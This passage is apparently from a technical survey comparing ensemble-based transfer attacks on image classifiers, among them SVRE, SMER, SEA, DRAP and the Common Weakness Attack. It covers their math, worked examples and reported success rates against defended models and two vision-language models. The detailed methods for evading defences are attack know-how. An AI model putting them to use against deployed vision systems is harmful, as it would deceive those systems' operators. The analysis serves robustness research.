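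$$\mathrm{Var}_k[\tilde g] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|d_k - \bar d\|^2, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|g_k(\tilde x) - \bar g(\tilde x)\|^2$$

for an uncorrected draw. Surrogates whose gradients differ greatly do no harm here as long as those gradients change in the same way from one image to the other. If moving the image by a distance $r$ changes each gradient by at most $Lr$, the variance of the corrected gradient is at most $L^2r^2$.

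Here is an example with three surrogates and an image that has a single pixel value.

| Surrogate drawn | Gradient at outer image | Gradient at trial image | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −2 + 2 + 1 = 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 6 | 4.67 | 0.67 |

An attack that uses one randomly chosen surrogate at the trial image gets a gradient of 3, 2 or −2, with variance 4.67. The correction lowers the variance to 0.67, and the best coefficient for these numbers, 5/6, would lower it to 0.5. The equal-weight ensemble at the same image always gives 1, so its variance is 0.

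The correction can also increase the variance. If the gradients at the trial image were 1, −2 and 4 instead, the corrected values would be −2, −2 and 7. Their variance would be 18, three times that of an uncorrected draw.

This could well happen inside SVRE, because the trial image can end up as far from the outer image as a finished adversarial example is from the original. A pixel value that starts unperturbed and always moves in the same direction reaches the cap of 16 after ten of the sixteen trial steps, each of size 1.6. Sign steps also keep a fixed length, so the trial and outer images do not converge to the same point as the parameters and the snapshot do in Johnson and Zhang's argument. Xiong and colleagues measured success rates and losses but not the variance of the corrected gradients, so it is unclear whether the correction still helps late in the loop.

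### Sampling variance and between-model variance

The example has two kinds of variance. Between-model variance is the spread of the surrogates' gradients around their mean at one image. At the trial image it is 4.67 for every attack, because it depends only on the surrogates and the image. Sampling variance is the noise from using one randomly drawn surrogate in place of the whole pool. It is 4.67 for plain draws, 0.67 for corrected draws and 0 for the equal-weight ensemble.

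SVRE's correction reduces the sampling variance that the attack creates by drawing surrogates at random. It does not reduce the differences among the three surrogates' gradients, although Xiong and colleagues write that SVRG reduces the variance of stochastic gradient descent, while they aim to reduce the "inherent gradient variance of multiple models". The equal-weight ensemble has no sampling variance, so lower sampling variance cannot explain any advantage SVRE has over it.

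The pool is only a small sample of the models an attacker might face. The correction cannot remove the resulting error, because it uses only gradients from the pool and on average returns their mean.

What SVRE does change is where the attack measures its gradients. With fused losses and an inner decay factor of 1, the total that the loop hands to the outer step is

$$\tilde G_M = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} g_{k_m}(\tilde x_m) + \sum_k \Big(\frac{M}{K} - n_k\Big)\, g_k(x_t),$$

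where $k_m$ is the surrogate drawn at trial step $m$ and $n_k$ is the number of times the loop drew surrogate $k$. If every surrogate comes up equally often, the second sum vanishes and the correction affects the total only through the path the trial images took. With 16 draws from four surrogates, each comes up four times on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the correction mostly compensates for an uneven draw. The rest of the total is a sum of gradients at 16 different images, where the equal-weight ensemble uses only the image it already has. This look-ahead is a more plausible source of SVRE's gains, and it leaves open whether the attack needs the correction at all.

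### Fused logits make the correction biased

The derivation above assumed fused losses, but Xiong and colleagues fuse logits by default. In that case $g^{ens}_t$ differs from $\bar g(x_t)$, and the mean of the corrected gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_k[\tilde g] = \bar g(\tilde x) + \big[g^{ens}_t - \bar g(x_t)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the difference between a single surrogate's gradient and the ensemble gradient at the outer image. SVRE uses the same term at the trial image, where the actual difference may not be the same.

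In an example with two surrogates and two classes, the margin is the correct class's logit minus the other's. If raising a pixel value by 1 lowers both surrogates' margins by 1, each loss gradient equals the probability of the wrong class. At the outer image the margins are 4 and −2, so the separate gradients are 0.02 and 0.88, with a mean of 0.45. Averaging the logits instead gives a margin of 1 and a gradient of 0.27. After the pixel value rises by 1, the margins are 3 and −3, and both methods give a gradient of 0.50. But the corrected gradient, averaged over the surrogates, is 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.32 rather than 0.50.

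Xiong and colleagues call the corrected gradient unbiased without limiting the claim to fused losses. The bias may have little effect, since the sign step discards the gradient's size, and in this example the sign is still right. Discarding the size also means that unbiased gradients would not guarantee unbiased sign steps. Fusing logits does not change the variance formula, because the ensemble gradient is the same whichever surrogate the loop draws.

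### Reported results

Xiong and colleagues compared SVRE with the equal-weight ensemble using five base attacks. These were I-FGSM; MI-FGSM; TIM, which smooths the gradient with a Gaussian kernel; TI-DIM, which also randomly resizes and pads the image; and SI-TI-DIM, which also averages gradients over copies of the image with scaled-down pixel values. They ran SVRE five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

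The table gives mean success rates in percent, with the equal-weight ensemble before each arrow and SVRE after it. The held-out test uses three of four ordinary convolutional networks as surrogates and the fourth as the target, in every combination. The other two columns use all four networks as surrogates.

| Base attack | Held-out network | 3 adversarially trained models | 9 other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
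| I-FGSM | 62.8 → 79.0 | 22.4 → 34.1 | 29.4 → 40.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 84.1 → 93.6 | 44.0 → 54.2 | 48.8 → 56.0 |
| TIM | 86.0 → 91.3 | 67.1 → 84.4 | 64.2 → 77.4 |
| TI-DIM | 93.3 → 96.1 | 83.1 → 93.0 | 77.0 → 86.1 |
| SI-TI-DIM | 97.1 → 98.4 | 94.4 → 97.4 | 89.8 → 93.6 |

SVRE performs better in every comparison. Its lead in the held-out column shrinks from 16 points to about one as the base attack gets stronger, largely because stronger attacks leave less room for improvement. SVRE eliminates 44% of the failures left by I-FGSM, 60% of those left by MI-FGSM and 44% of those left by SI-TI-DIM.

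The 16-point gain with I-FGSM is hard to interpret because part of it may come from accumulating gradients. Plain I-FGSM has no momentum, but Xiong and colleagues let SVRE accumulate gradients in its inner loop even here, because it transferred better that way. Ordinary momentum alone raises the equal-weight ensemble from 62.8% to 84.1%, a larger gain than SVRE adds to I-FGSM.

SVRE's gains varied widely across the nine defences. With MI-FGSM as the base attack, SVRE raised the success rate against JPEG compression from 75.9% to 89.1%. The rate rose only from 36.9% to 39.1% against randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, and from 27.3% to 28.5% against NRP, a network that cleans the image before classification. Adding TIM to the base attack increased SVRE's gain against each of these two defences to about 15 percentage points.

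All the surrogates were convolutional networks, and the three adversarially trained models were versions of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, which were both in the pool. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well SVRE transfers to targets with a different architecture, on which it has sometimes done worse than the equal-weight ensemble in later tests. SVRE also used nine times as many gradient evaluations per outer iteration, and in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) it did not improve targeted attacks at matched gradient counts.

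Xiong and colleagues also found that the finished images from SVRE and the equal-weight ensemble produced similar losses on the surrogates, but SVRE's images produced clearly higher losses on the adversarially trained targets. This suggests that SVRE finds a point that generalises better, rather than one with a higher loss on the surrogates. It fits Yao and colleagues' classification of SVRE as an attack that improves their vulnerability term by changing the optimisation, without diversifying the surrogates.

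### The length and reach of the inner loop

Xiong and colleagues varied SVRE's number of trial steps, $M$, from 0 to 32 in increments of four, with 0 standing for the equal-weight ensemble. Success on the adversarially trained targets rose with $M$, peaked at around 16 and then fell. Lower sampling noise cannot explain the rise, because a single trial step has no sampling noise and later steps can only add some. The obvious candidate is that more trial steps let the attack look further ahead.

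The SVRE paper attributes the fall after the peak to too many trial steps overfitting the current model. Stale corrections could also contribute, since more steps take the trial image further from the point where SVRE computed the stored gradients. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the variance along the loop.

Their test of the inner step size also counts against the noise explanation. They kept $M$ fixed and doubled $\beta$ repeatedly from 0.1 to 25.6, and the best step size differed between base attacks. If only noise mattered, the smallest step would be best for every base attack, because it keeps the trial image close to the outer one, where the correction is nearly exact. For the main comparisons, they left $\beta$ at 1.6 for every attack.

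$M$ was chosen by testing on the same three adversarially trained models that appear in the main results, which in the training analogy amounts to tuning on the test data. Since the peak near 16 appeared with different base attacks, this tuning probably did not create the gain, but it may have inflated it somewhat.

### Variance tuning on one surrogate

SVRE is easy to confuse with variance tuning, an earlier method that Kun He, one of SVRE's five creators, also worked on. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, also took their inspiration from SVRG and similar optimizers, but their method samples nearby images and needs only one surrogate. At each iteration it draws $N = 20$ random images around the current one and computes

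$$V(x_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x_t, y),$$

where each entry of $r_i$ is uniform between $-1.5\varepsilon$ and $1.5\varepsilon$, or ±24 on the usual scale. Wang and He call $V$ the gradient variance, but it is a vector, the difference between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at the image itself. Adding it to the next iteration's gradient turns MI-FGSM into VMI-FGSM, which accumulates

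$$\nabla_x J(x_t, y) - \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}, y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_{t-1} + r_i, y)$$

after dividing it by its $L_1$ norm. This has the same form as SVRE's corrected gradient: a gradient at the new image, minus one at the old image, plus an average at the old image. In SVRE the average runs over surrogates, and in VMI-FGSM over neighbouring images.

The gains were large even with one surrogate. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate against Inception v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%, and against an adversarially trained Inception v3 from 13.1% to 32.8%. These attacks used only one model, so between-model variance cannot have limited them.

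The size of the neighbourhood strongly affected transfer. Sampling within $0.2\varepsilon$ already improved it markedly. Success peaked at $1.5\varepsilon$ on normally trained networks but was still rising at that size on adversarially trained ones. Using more than 20 samples added little.

Variance tuning also works with several surrogates. Wang and He fused the logits of four convolutional networks and attacked three adversarially trained models. Mean success rose from 33.0% with MI-FGSM to 60.4% with VMI-FGSM. Xiong and colleagues tested SVRE on the same three targets with a nearly identical surrogate pool, and mean success rose from 44.0% with MI-FGSM to 54.2% with SVRE. The two MI-FGSM baselines differ by 11 points, more than SVRE's 10.2-point gain, so these results don't show which method is better. Xiong and colleagues did not use VMI-FGSM as a base attack.

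Another single-surrogate method isolates the look-ahead more directly, because it draws no surrogates at random and has no correction. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave MI-FGSM an inner loop that takes several small trial steps and averages the gradients along the way. They report that this method, combined with pruning unimportant neurons from the surrogate, averaged 94.5% success on five undefended targets, against 87.9% for the latest gradient-based attacks at the time.

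Direction tuning helped less in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. Averaged over the 12 other models, MI-FGSM reached 33.1%, direction tuning 36.3% and VMI-FGSM 48.8%. MEF, a newer attack that samples neighbouring images to find regions where the loss is flat, reached 75.7%. So an inner loop can improve transfer without any variance between models, but direction tuning's gain of about three points over MI-FGSM is small next to the nine or so that SVRE added in its own held-out test. This may be because SVRE's inner loop can move further. Direction tuning divides one ordinary step among all its trial steps, which keeps every pixel value in its trial images within 1.6 of the outer image, while SVRE's trial images can move ten times as far from an unperturbed image before they reach the cap.

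## Stepping on one sampled model at a time

SVRE steps on one surrogate at a time inside its loop and corrects each step towards the pool's average. Another group of attacks omits the correction, so each surrogate moves the image in its own direction. In the training analogy, the equal-weight ensemble is full-batch gradient descent, while these attacks are closer to mini-batch descent, which uses a few examples at a time.

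Attacking one sampled model at a time predates SVRE. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, credit the one-at-a-time update to Ghost Networks, a 2020 attack that makes many variants of one network by dropping out neurons and perturbing skip connections. Also in 2020, Che and colleagues split their surrogates into small batches, attacked the batches in series and carried a long-term memory of past gradients from each batch to the next. *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (2021), by Yuan and colleagues, samples surrogates from a model zoo and uses some to simulate the attack and another to simulate the unknown target. LGV, another early method, trains a network further at a high learning rate to get several models, then attacks them one after another in random order.

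### How SMER works

SMER (Tang et al., CVPR 2024) has the same two-level structure as SVRE and also defaults to $M = 16$ trial steps for a pool of four models.

Unlike SVRE, which draws its surrogates independently, SMER goes through all of them in random order before any comes up again, so 16 trial steps visit each of four surrogates exactly four times. With surrogate $k$ next in the order, a trial step is

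$$\tilde G_{m+1} = \tilde G_m + \frac{\nabla_x J(w_k z_k(\tilde x_m), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(w_k z_k(\tilde x_m), y)\|_1}, \qquad \tilde x_{m+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\{\tilde x_m + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde G_{m+1})\},$$

where $z_k$ is the surrogate's vector of logits and $w_k$ its current weight. The decay factor is 1, so it does not appear. After the loop, SMER divides $\tilde G_M$ by its $L_1$ norm, adds it to the outer momentum and takes an ordinary sign step from the real image $x_t$. A random order gave about 5% higher success than a fixed one.

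### What the reinforcement learning does

SMER also adjusts the weights at every trial step. It computes the loss of the weighted pool,

$$R = J\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i(\tilde x_m),\, y\Big),$$

and takes one step of gradient descent on $-\ln R$ with respect to the weights, at a learning rate of 0.02. Tang and colleagues call the weights agents and $R$ the reward, and they describe the procedure as model-based reinforcement learning. But SMER has no policy to learn and does no exploration. The stated aim is the total reward over the whole attack, yet each update uses only the current loss, whose gradient the attacker can compute exactly. This is ordinary gradient ascent on the pool's loss, with the logarithm changing only the step length.

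The gradient shows which surrogates gain weight. If $p$ is the weighted pool's vector of class probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_i} = \sum_c p_c\, z_{i,c} - z_{i,y}.$$

This is negative for a surrogate that strongly favours the correct label and positive for one that strongly favours the pool's likely wrong labels. The update therefore tends to shift weight towards surrogates that the trial image already fools.

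Suppose there are two classes and two surrogates, each with weight 0.5. Surrogate A has a logit of 3 for the correct label and 1 for the wrong one, and surrogate B has 0 and 2. The weighted sums for the two labels are both 1.5, so the reward $R$ is 0.69. One update lowers A's weight to 0.47 and raises B's to 0.53, and $R$ rises to 0.75, although the image is the same and A still classifies it correctly.

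These weights also have surprisingly little influence on the attack. Writing out the gradient of a single trial step gives

$$\nabla_x J(w_k z_k, y) = w_k(1-p_y)\Big[\sum_{c\neq y} q_c \nabla_x z_{k,c} - \nabla_x z_{k,y}\Big],$$

where $p$ now comes from surrogate $k$ alone, with its logits multiplied by $w_k$, and $q_c = p_c/(1-p_y)$ is the share of the wrong-label probability that goes to label $c$. Dividing by the $L_1$ norm cancels both factors in front of the bracket, provided the weight is positive. A surrogate with weight 0.1 then pushes the trial image exactly as hard as one with weight 0.6.

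The weight affects the step only through the shares $q_c$. If two wrong labels have logits of 5 and 3, their probabilities are in the ratio 7.4 to 1 at a weight of 1, and 1.6 to 1 at a weight of 0.25. A lower weight thus spreads the push more evenly over the wrong labels. With only two classes, there is one wrong label, so the weight has no effect. Tang and colleagues introduced the weights to adjust how much each surrogate contributes, but the normalisation in the published algorithm removes that difference.

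The same normalisation probably matters more than the weights. It cancels $1-p_y$, the factor that makes gradients larger for surrogates the image already fools and so gives those surrogates more influence on an average. SVRE's published loop omits this step.

### Results and ablation

The table gives mean success rates in percent for attacks built on MI-FGSM, with four convolutional surrogates. The six input defences include JPEG compression and random resizing. AdaEA is the adaptive-weight attack with a disagreement filter.

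| Attack | 3 adversarially trained models | 6 input defences | 3 robust transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight ensemble | 44.0 | 55.6 | 52.9 |
| SVRE | 54.2 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| AdaEA | 37.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| SMER | 62.1 | 81.6 | 64.6 |

SMER leads in every column, although the first two figures for adversarially trained models are identical to those in SVRE's own paper. On these models, SMER beat SVRE by 15.2 points with I-FGSM as the base attack, 7.9 with MI-FGSM and 3.4 with TI-DIM. In the mixed-pool test, where SVRE lost ground on transformers, SMER reached 90.8% on convolutional targets and 88.4% on transformers. It also did far better in targeted attacks on adversarially trained models, reaching 27.3% with TI-DIM, compared with 5.1% for SVRE and 2.3% for equal weights.

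The lead disappears in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where the averages over the nine models outside the surrogate pool are 52.2% for equal weights, 51.4% for SVRE, 52.6% for AdaEA and 51.7% for SMER. These averages differ by just over a percentage point at most, whereas Tang and colleagues, also building on MI-FGSM, found gaps of up to 26 points between the same four methods.

In their ablation, Tang and colleagues started from the equal-weight attack on fused logits, added reweighing, and then added the one-model-at-a-time steps to get SMER. Success rose at each stage for all three base attacks. But they did not test sampling surrogates with fixed weights, so the ablation cannot show what reweighing adds to SMER. In the second version, the attack multiplies the logits by the weights before summing them, so the weights control how much each surrogate counts. They no longer control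 this once the attack uses one surrogate per step and normalises its gradient. A gain from reweighing in the fused attack is therefore weak evidence of its value in SMER.

### The loop or the correction

SMER keeps SVRE's look-ahead but drops the variance correction, and it still scores higher than SVRE in Tang and colleagues' tests. An attack can evidently do well without the correction. The correction may still be useful, because SMER also balances the order of the surrogates, normalises their gradients and adjusts their weights, and any of these could compensate for its absence.

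A rerun by another group is more informative. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods against the same eight targets, including convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. They used two pools of four surrogates, one standard and one taken from a collection of 20 models.

| Base attack and pool | Equal weights | SVRE | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|
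| MI-FGSM, standard pool | 45.2 | 56.4 | 56.0 |
| TIM, standard pool | 57.9 | 69.9 | 71.5 |
| MI-FGSM, 4 from 20 models | 72.6 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| TIM, 4 from 20 models | 79.0 | 82.5 | 81.1 |

Both methods beat equal weights every time, and they never differ from each other by more than 1.6 points. This would fit a gain that came from the 16-step loop they share. The correction and SMER's changes probably both do very little, although they could also improve the results by similar amounts.

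Another measurement by Yang and colleagues suggests why dropping the correction might do no harm. They compared the surrogates' average gradients at consecutive iterations. The cosine was only 0.0023, even when the attack used the same three surrogates throughout. If a single step that changes each pixel value by 1.6 turns the gradient by almost 90 degrees, the gradients that SVRE stores at the outer image are out of date by its second trial step. A correction based on uncorrelated gradients of similar size roughly doubles the variance. This evidence is indirect because it concerns average gradients rather than each surrogate's own, but it makes it hard to believe that the correction helps.

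SMER clearly beat SVRE in one other outside test. Zheng and colleagues used five surrogates, two of them adversarially trained, and measured averages over 31 targets of 33.8% for SMER and 26.6% for SVRE. The gradients in such a pool probably differ greatly in length, so SMER's normalisation may matter more than it would with ordinary convolutional networks.

The missing experiment would run the same loop with the correction on and off, using fixed weights, the same normalisation and the same order of surrogates. A further run with reweighing would show whether it justifies the extra computation. Calculating each reward requires every surrogate's output, which adds 64 forward passes to each outer iteration with a pool of four. In Yang and colleagues' test with the standard pool, SMER took 100 minutes for 1,000 images, compared with 46 for SVRE and about five for equal weights.

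### Changing the surrogates between iterations

Yang and colleagues' own method, the Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), moves the sampling from the inner loop to the outer iterations. At each iteration it draws $m$ models at random from the $s$ available, averages their logits with equal weights and takes an ordinary MI-FGSM step on the real image. It uses no trial images or adaptive weights. Ten iterations require $10m$ gradient evaluations per image, regardless of $s$.

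A small experiment motivated the design. With the same three surrogates at every iteration, MI-FGSM averaged 30.8% success on four defended models. Adding a fourth surrogate to the pool but still using three per iteration raised this to 35.1%, almost the same as the 35.2% from using all four every time.

Yang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of diversity. Within-iteration diversity comes from the number of models that share a step, which determines how much computation the attack needs. Cross-iteration diversity comes from the number of different models used over the whole attack, and increasing it takes no extra computation once the attacker has the models. They argue that both improve transfer, so an attacker should keep the number of models per step fixed and use more different models over the whole attack.

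The experiment supports the practical advice better than the gradient measurements support the theory. The cosine between successive average gradients, used to measure cross-iteration diversity, fell from 0.0023 with three models to 0.0022 with four. Random directions in an image of this size would produce differences of about 0.0001 even after averaging over 1,000 images. The image and the models also both change between iterations, so the measure mixes their effects.

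Momentum is a more concrete explanation, because a model left out of one iteration still influences the step through its earlier contributions to the running sum. When SEA uses three of four models, each is used in 7.5 of the ten iterations on average. The final running sum then resembles the one the full pool would have produced, with three quarters of the computation.

SEA gains much more from a large collection. Its surrogates here came from 20 pretrained convolutional networks. The success rates are averages over eight targets, with MI-FGSM as the base attack.

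| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same 4 models every time | 40 | 72.6 |
| SEA, 4 of 20 | 40 | 88.4 |
| All 20 models every time | 200 | 93.2 |

With the same computation as an ensemble of four fixed models, SEA closes about three quarters of the gap between that ensemble and one of all 20 models. Over eight base attacks, SEA gained an average of 8.5 points, from about three with the strongest attacks to 15.8 with MI-FGSM. With two models per iteration, and so half the gradient evaluations of the fixed ensemble, it still reached 82% to 86% in different tests.

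The fixed ensemble's score depends on which four models it contains. In a separate test with a slightly different set of targets, four VGG networks reached 65.6% and a mixture of four architectures reached 78.5%. A well-chosen fixed pool would therefore narrow SEA's lead, though probably not eliminate it. Yang and colleagues also don't test using all 20 models for two iterations with steps five times as large, an obvious alternative that requires the same amount of computation.

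How SEA samples has a modest effect. If each iteration draws its models independently, the expected number of different models after $T$ iterations is

$$n = s\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{s}\right)^T\right].$$

Drawing two of 20 models independently at each of ten iterations uses about 13 different models on average. Drawing without replacement across iterations uses all 20 exactly once, and it raised success from 83.5% to 85.5%. A more elaborate scheme with learned sampling probabilities scored 83.0%. As in SMER, covering every surrogate evenly worked better than sampling them independently at random. Success rose steeply as the collection grew from four models to 20, and more slowly from 20 to 40.

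SEA also beat SMER with four models per iteration, by 88.4% to 80.4%, and took six minutes rather than 93. But SEA had 20 surrogates and SMER had only four, so the comparison mainly shows the value of more models. The two methods also do not combine especially well. With plain MI-FGSM, using three of four models in rotation worked as well as using all four. Inside SMER, the rotation lowered success from 56.0% to 51.1%, perhaps because the inner loop already cycles through the surrogates and gets shorter when one is left out.

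Yang and colleagues also tested the images on two vision-language models, asking each for a one-word label. SEA changed the label for 52 of 100 images on Qwen and 50 on ChatGLM, while the fixed ensemble changed 40 and 39. This test counts any changed word as a success, even a synonym, so the difference between the methods is more meaningful than the rates.

### Sampling from a mixture of distributions

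An attacker who runs out of pretrained models can make more. Zheng and colleagues treat the pool of surrogates as samples from a probability distribution over trained networks. They bound the attack's expected failure on the target by three main quantities: its worst failure on the surrogates within a small neighbourhood of the image, the mismatch between the surrogate and target distributions, and a term that shrinks as the number of sampled surrogates grows. The attacker cannot measure the mismatch, because the target is unknown, but can try to reduce it by including many kinds of model in the pool.

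For this they mix five distributions, each centred on a different network: ordinary versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B, and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT-S. They train each network for 40 more epochs at a fairly high constant learning rate and save a checkpoint after every epoch, which gives 200 surrogates. Successive checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so they are not the independent samples that the theory assumes.

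The attack, called DRAP, takes one checkpoint from each of the five groups in turn until it has used all 200. Before each update after the first 25, it takes five small trial steps in the direction that weakens the attack on the current checkpoint. It then computes the gradient at the resulting point and applies it, with momentum, to the image as it was before the trial steps. This favours images that still fool the model after a small disturbance, as the first term of the bound requires. Each of the first 25 updates needs one gradient evaluation and each later update needs six, for a total of 1,075 per image.

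Zheng and colleagues used a tight perturbation cap of 4/255 and 31 targets. DRAP averaged 46.2%, compared with 33.8% for SMER and 30.1% for MI-FGSM on the five original networks. Without the search for unfavourable points, DRAP still reached 43.6%, so most of its advantage over those attacks came from the 200 checkpoints or from stepping through them one by one.

Their comparison of ways to use the same checkpoints helps separate these two. One method averages the surrogates' gradients in batches, and another steps on each surrogate in succession. Both compute the unfavourable point jointly, while DRAP finds a separate one for each surrogate.

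| Target models (success, %) | Averaged gradients | Successive steps | DRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 77.4 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| Ordinary transformers | 47.0 | 39.0 | 42.6 |
| Adversarially trained convolutional | 19.9 | 23.9 | 24.9 |
| Adversarially trained transformers | 14.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| All 31 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 46.2 |

Successive steps gain only one point overall. They help on three groups of targets, perhaps because they favour directions that successive surrogates share. On ordinary transformers they lose eight points, which is some evidence against Tang and colleagues' argument that averaging does the most harm when architectures differ. The larger pool appears to matter much more than the order of the steps. The clearest benefit of successive steps is lower memory use. DRAP needed about 10 GB of graphics memory, while the methods that load the whole pool for each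 update needed 17 GB or more.

The range of model types in the pool matters more than the number of checkpoints of each type. Removing all the ordinary convolutional surrogates lowered success on ordinary convolutional targets by 32.5 points, but removing half of any one type made little difference. Zheng and colleagues advise an attacker with few models to mix ordinary and adversarially trained ones before mixing architectures.

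Transforming the image can also provide this variety, without extra checkpoints. SIA, which applies different transformations to different regions of the image, averaged 45.1% using just the five original networks. It did better than DRAP on ordinary targets but worse on adversarially trained ones. SIA also needs no extra training, whereas DRAP needs 40 epochs for each of five networks, which are not included in its total of 1,075 gradient evaluations.

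Attacks on sampled checkpoints had mixed results in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. MBA trains a surrogate further to estimate a distribution over its parameters, then attacks several samples together. It had the highest average of any ensemble method, and on the nine models outside the surrogate pool it reached 63.0%, compared with 52.2% for equal weights. LGV, which steps through its checkpoints one by one, reached only 44.4%.

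## Aligning gradients and removing conflict between them

Unlike SMER and SEA, some attacks try to reduce the disagreement between the directions in which surrogates push an image. The Common Weakness Attack searches for images at which the surrogates' gradients agree. Methods borrowed from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, instead alter the gradients at the current image before combining them.

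### Peaks that are broad and close together

The Common Weakness Attack comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a different group from the one behind AdaEA. For each model $k$, let $p_k$ be the local maximum of the loss $J_k$ nearest to the adversarial image $x$. The gradient is zero at a peak, so a second-order Taylor expansion gives

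$$J_k(x) \approx J_k(p_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_k)^\top A_k (x-p_k),$$

where $A_k$ is the curvature at the peak (minus the matrix of second derivatives). An image therefore has a high loss on a model if the peak is high, if the image is close to it, or if the peak is broad. Chen, Zhang and colleagues set the height aside because earlier proofs found that local optima in neural networks are about equally good. Those proofs concern a network's parameters, and it is unclear whether they carry over to pixels.

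That leaves the quadratic term, which they bound by separating breadth from distance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_k)^\top A_k (x-p_k)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|A_k\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_k\|^2\big].$$

The expectation runs over models, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The bound assumes zero covariance between curvature and squared distance. If two models have curvatures of 1 and 3 and squared distances of 1 and 3, respectively, the average product is 5 but the product of the averages is 4, so the bound fails. It still holds if sharper peaks tend to be nearer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call curvature and distance independent on intuitive grounds and do not measure their covariance.

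The second bound replaces distance, which is hard to compute, with gradients. Near a peak, $g_k \approx -A_k(x-p_k)$, so the distance is at most $\|A_k^{-1}\|_F\,\|g_k\|$. If $x$ also maximises the summed loss of the $K$ surrogates, their gradients add up to zero, and

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|x-p_k\|^2 \;\le\; -\frac{2M}{K}\sum_{j<k}\langle g_j, g_k\rangle, \qquad M = \max_k \|A_k^{-1}\|_F^2.$$

Raising the inner products should therefore bring the peaks closer. This requires $M$ to be finite and preferably small, but a loss that barely depends on some pixels has almost no curvature in those directions, so $M$ is very large. Shrinking $A_k$ also tightens the first bound but loosens the second, because $\|A_k\|_F\|A_k^{-1}\|_F$ is at least the number of pixel values.

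A more basic problem is that the second bound gives little support for maximising cosine similarity, as the attack does. When the gradients sum to zero, the right-hand side equals $\frac{M}{K}\sum_k\|g_k\|^2$, so it depends only on the gradients' lengths, which cosine similarity ignores. With two surrogates, $g_2 = -g_1$ at such an image, and the cosine is −1 however close the image is to both peaks. Making the gradients shorter improves the bound, but making them point the same way is impossible there. Maximising cosine similarity could still work for other reasons.

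### The flatness step and the serial step

The attack pursues breadth and closeness with separate steps. One outer iteration, on the usual 0 to 255 scale, runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the fused-logit loss at $x_t$ and move a trial image by a sign step of about 1.07 in the direction that weakens the attack.
2. Take the surrogates one after another. Divide each one's gradient by its Euclidean length, add it to an inner momentum, and move the trial image by $\beta$ times that momentum.
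3. Subtract $x_t$ from the final trial image and add the difference to the outer momentum.
4. Move the real image by a sign step of 3.2.

Step 1, the flatness step, comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that improves a model at the worst nearby point instead of at its current parameters. Like the trial steps in DRAP, the step favours broad peaks. Step 2 is the serial step, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues call the cosine similarity encourager. They took the idea from a 2018 meta-learning paper by Nichol and colleagues.

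It isn't obvious why stepping on one model after another should make gradients agree. To see why, leave out the momentum and the normalisation, and let the attack take a small step $\beta g_k$ on each surrogate in turn. By the time it reaches surrogate $k$, the earlier steps have already moved the image, so the gradient has changed to

$$g_k(\tilde x) \approx g_k + \beta H_k \sum_{j\text{ before }k} g_j,$$

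where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J_k$, and $g_k$ and $H_k$ without an argument refer to the starting image. Adding up all the steps gives a total move of

$$\beta\sum_k g_k + \beta^2\sum_k\sum_{j\text{ before }k} H_k g_j.$$

In a random order, $j$ comes before $k$ half the time. On average, each pair therefore contributes $\frac{\beta^2}{2}(H_k g_j + H_j g_k)$. By the product rule, the expression in brackets is the gradient of $\langle g_j, g_k\rangle$, so the average move is approximately

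$$\beta\,\nabla_x\Big[\sum_k J_k + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j<k}\langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary ensemble gradient. The second increases the inner products between the surrogates' gradients, and the attack obtains this term without computing second derivatives.

This extra term can slow the attack, as an example with one pixel value shows. Let $g_1 = 4 - x$ and $g_2 = 6 - 2x$, with $x = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Stepping on surrogate 1 first takes the pixel to 0.92, and stepping on surrogate 2 first takes it to 0.94. The average is 0.93, while a single step along the sum of the two gradients would reach 1.0. The derivative of $g_1g_2$ at zero is −14, so the extra term is $\frac{\beta^2}{2}\times(-14) = -0.07$, which is the difference between 0.93 and 1.0. The term is negative because both gradients already point the same way, so their product can grow only if they get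 larger, and they are larger further from the peaks.

Dividing each gradient by its length removes most of this effect. The extra term then has roughly the effect of raising the cosine between the gradients, provided their lengths change little during the loop.

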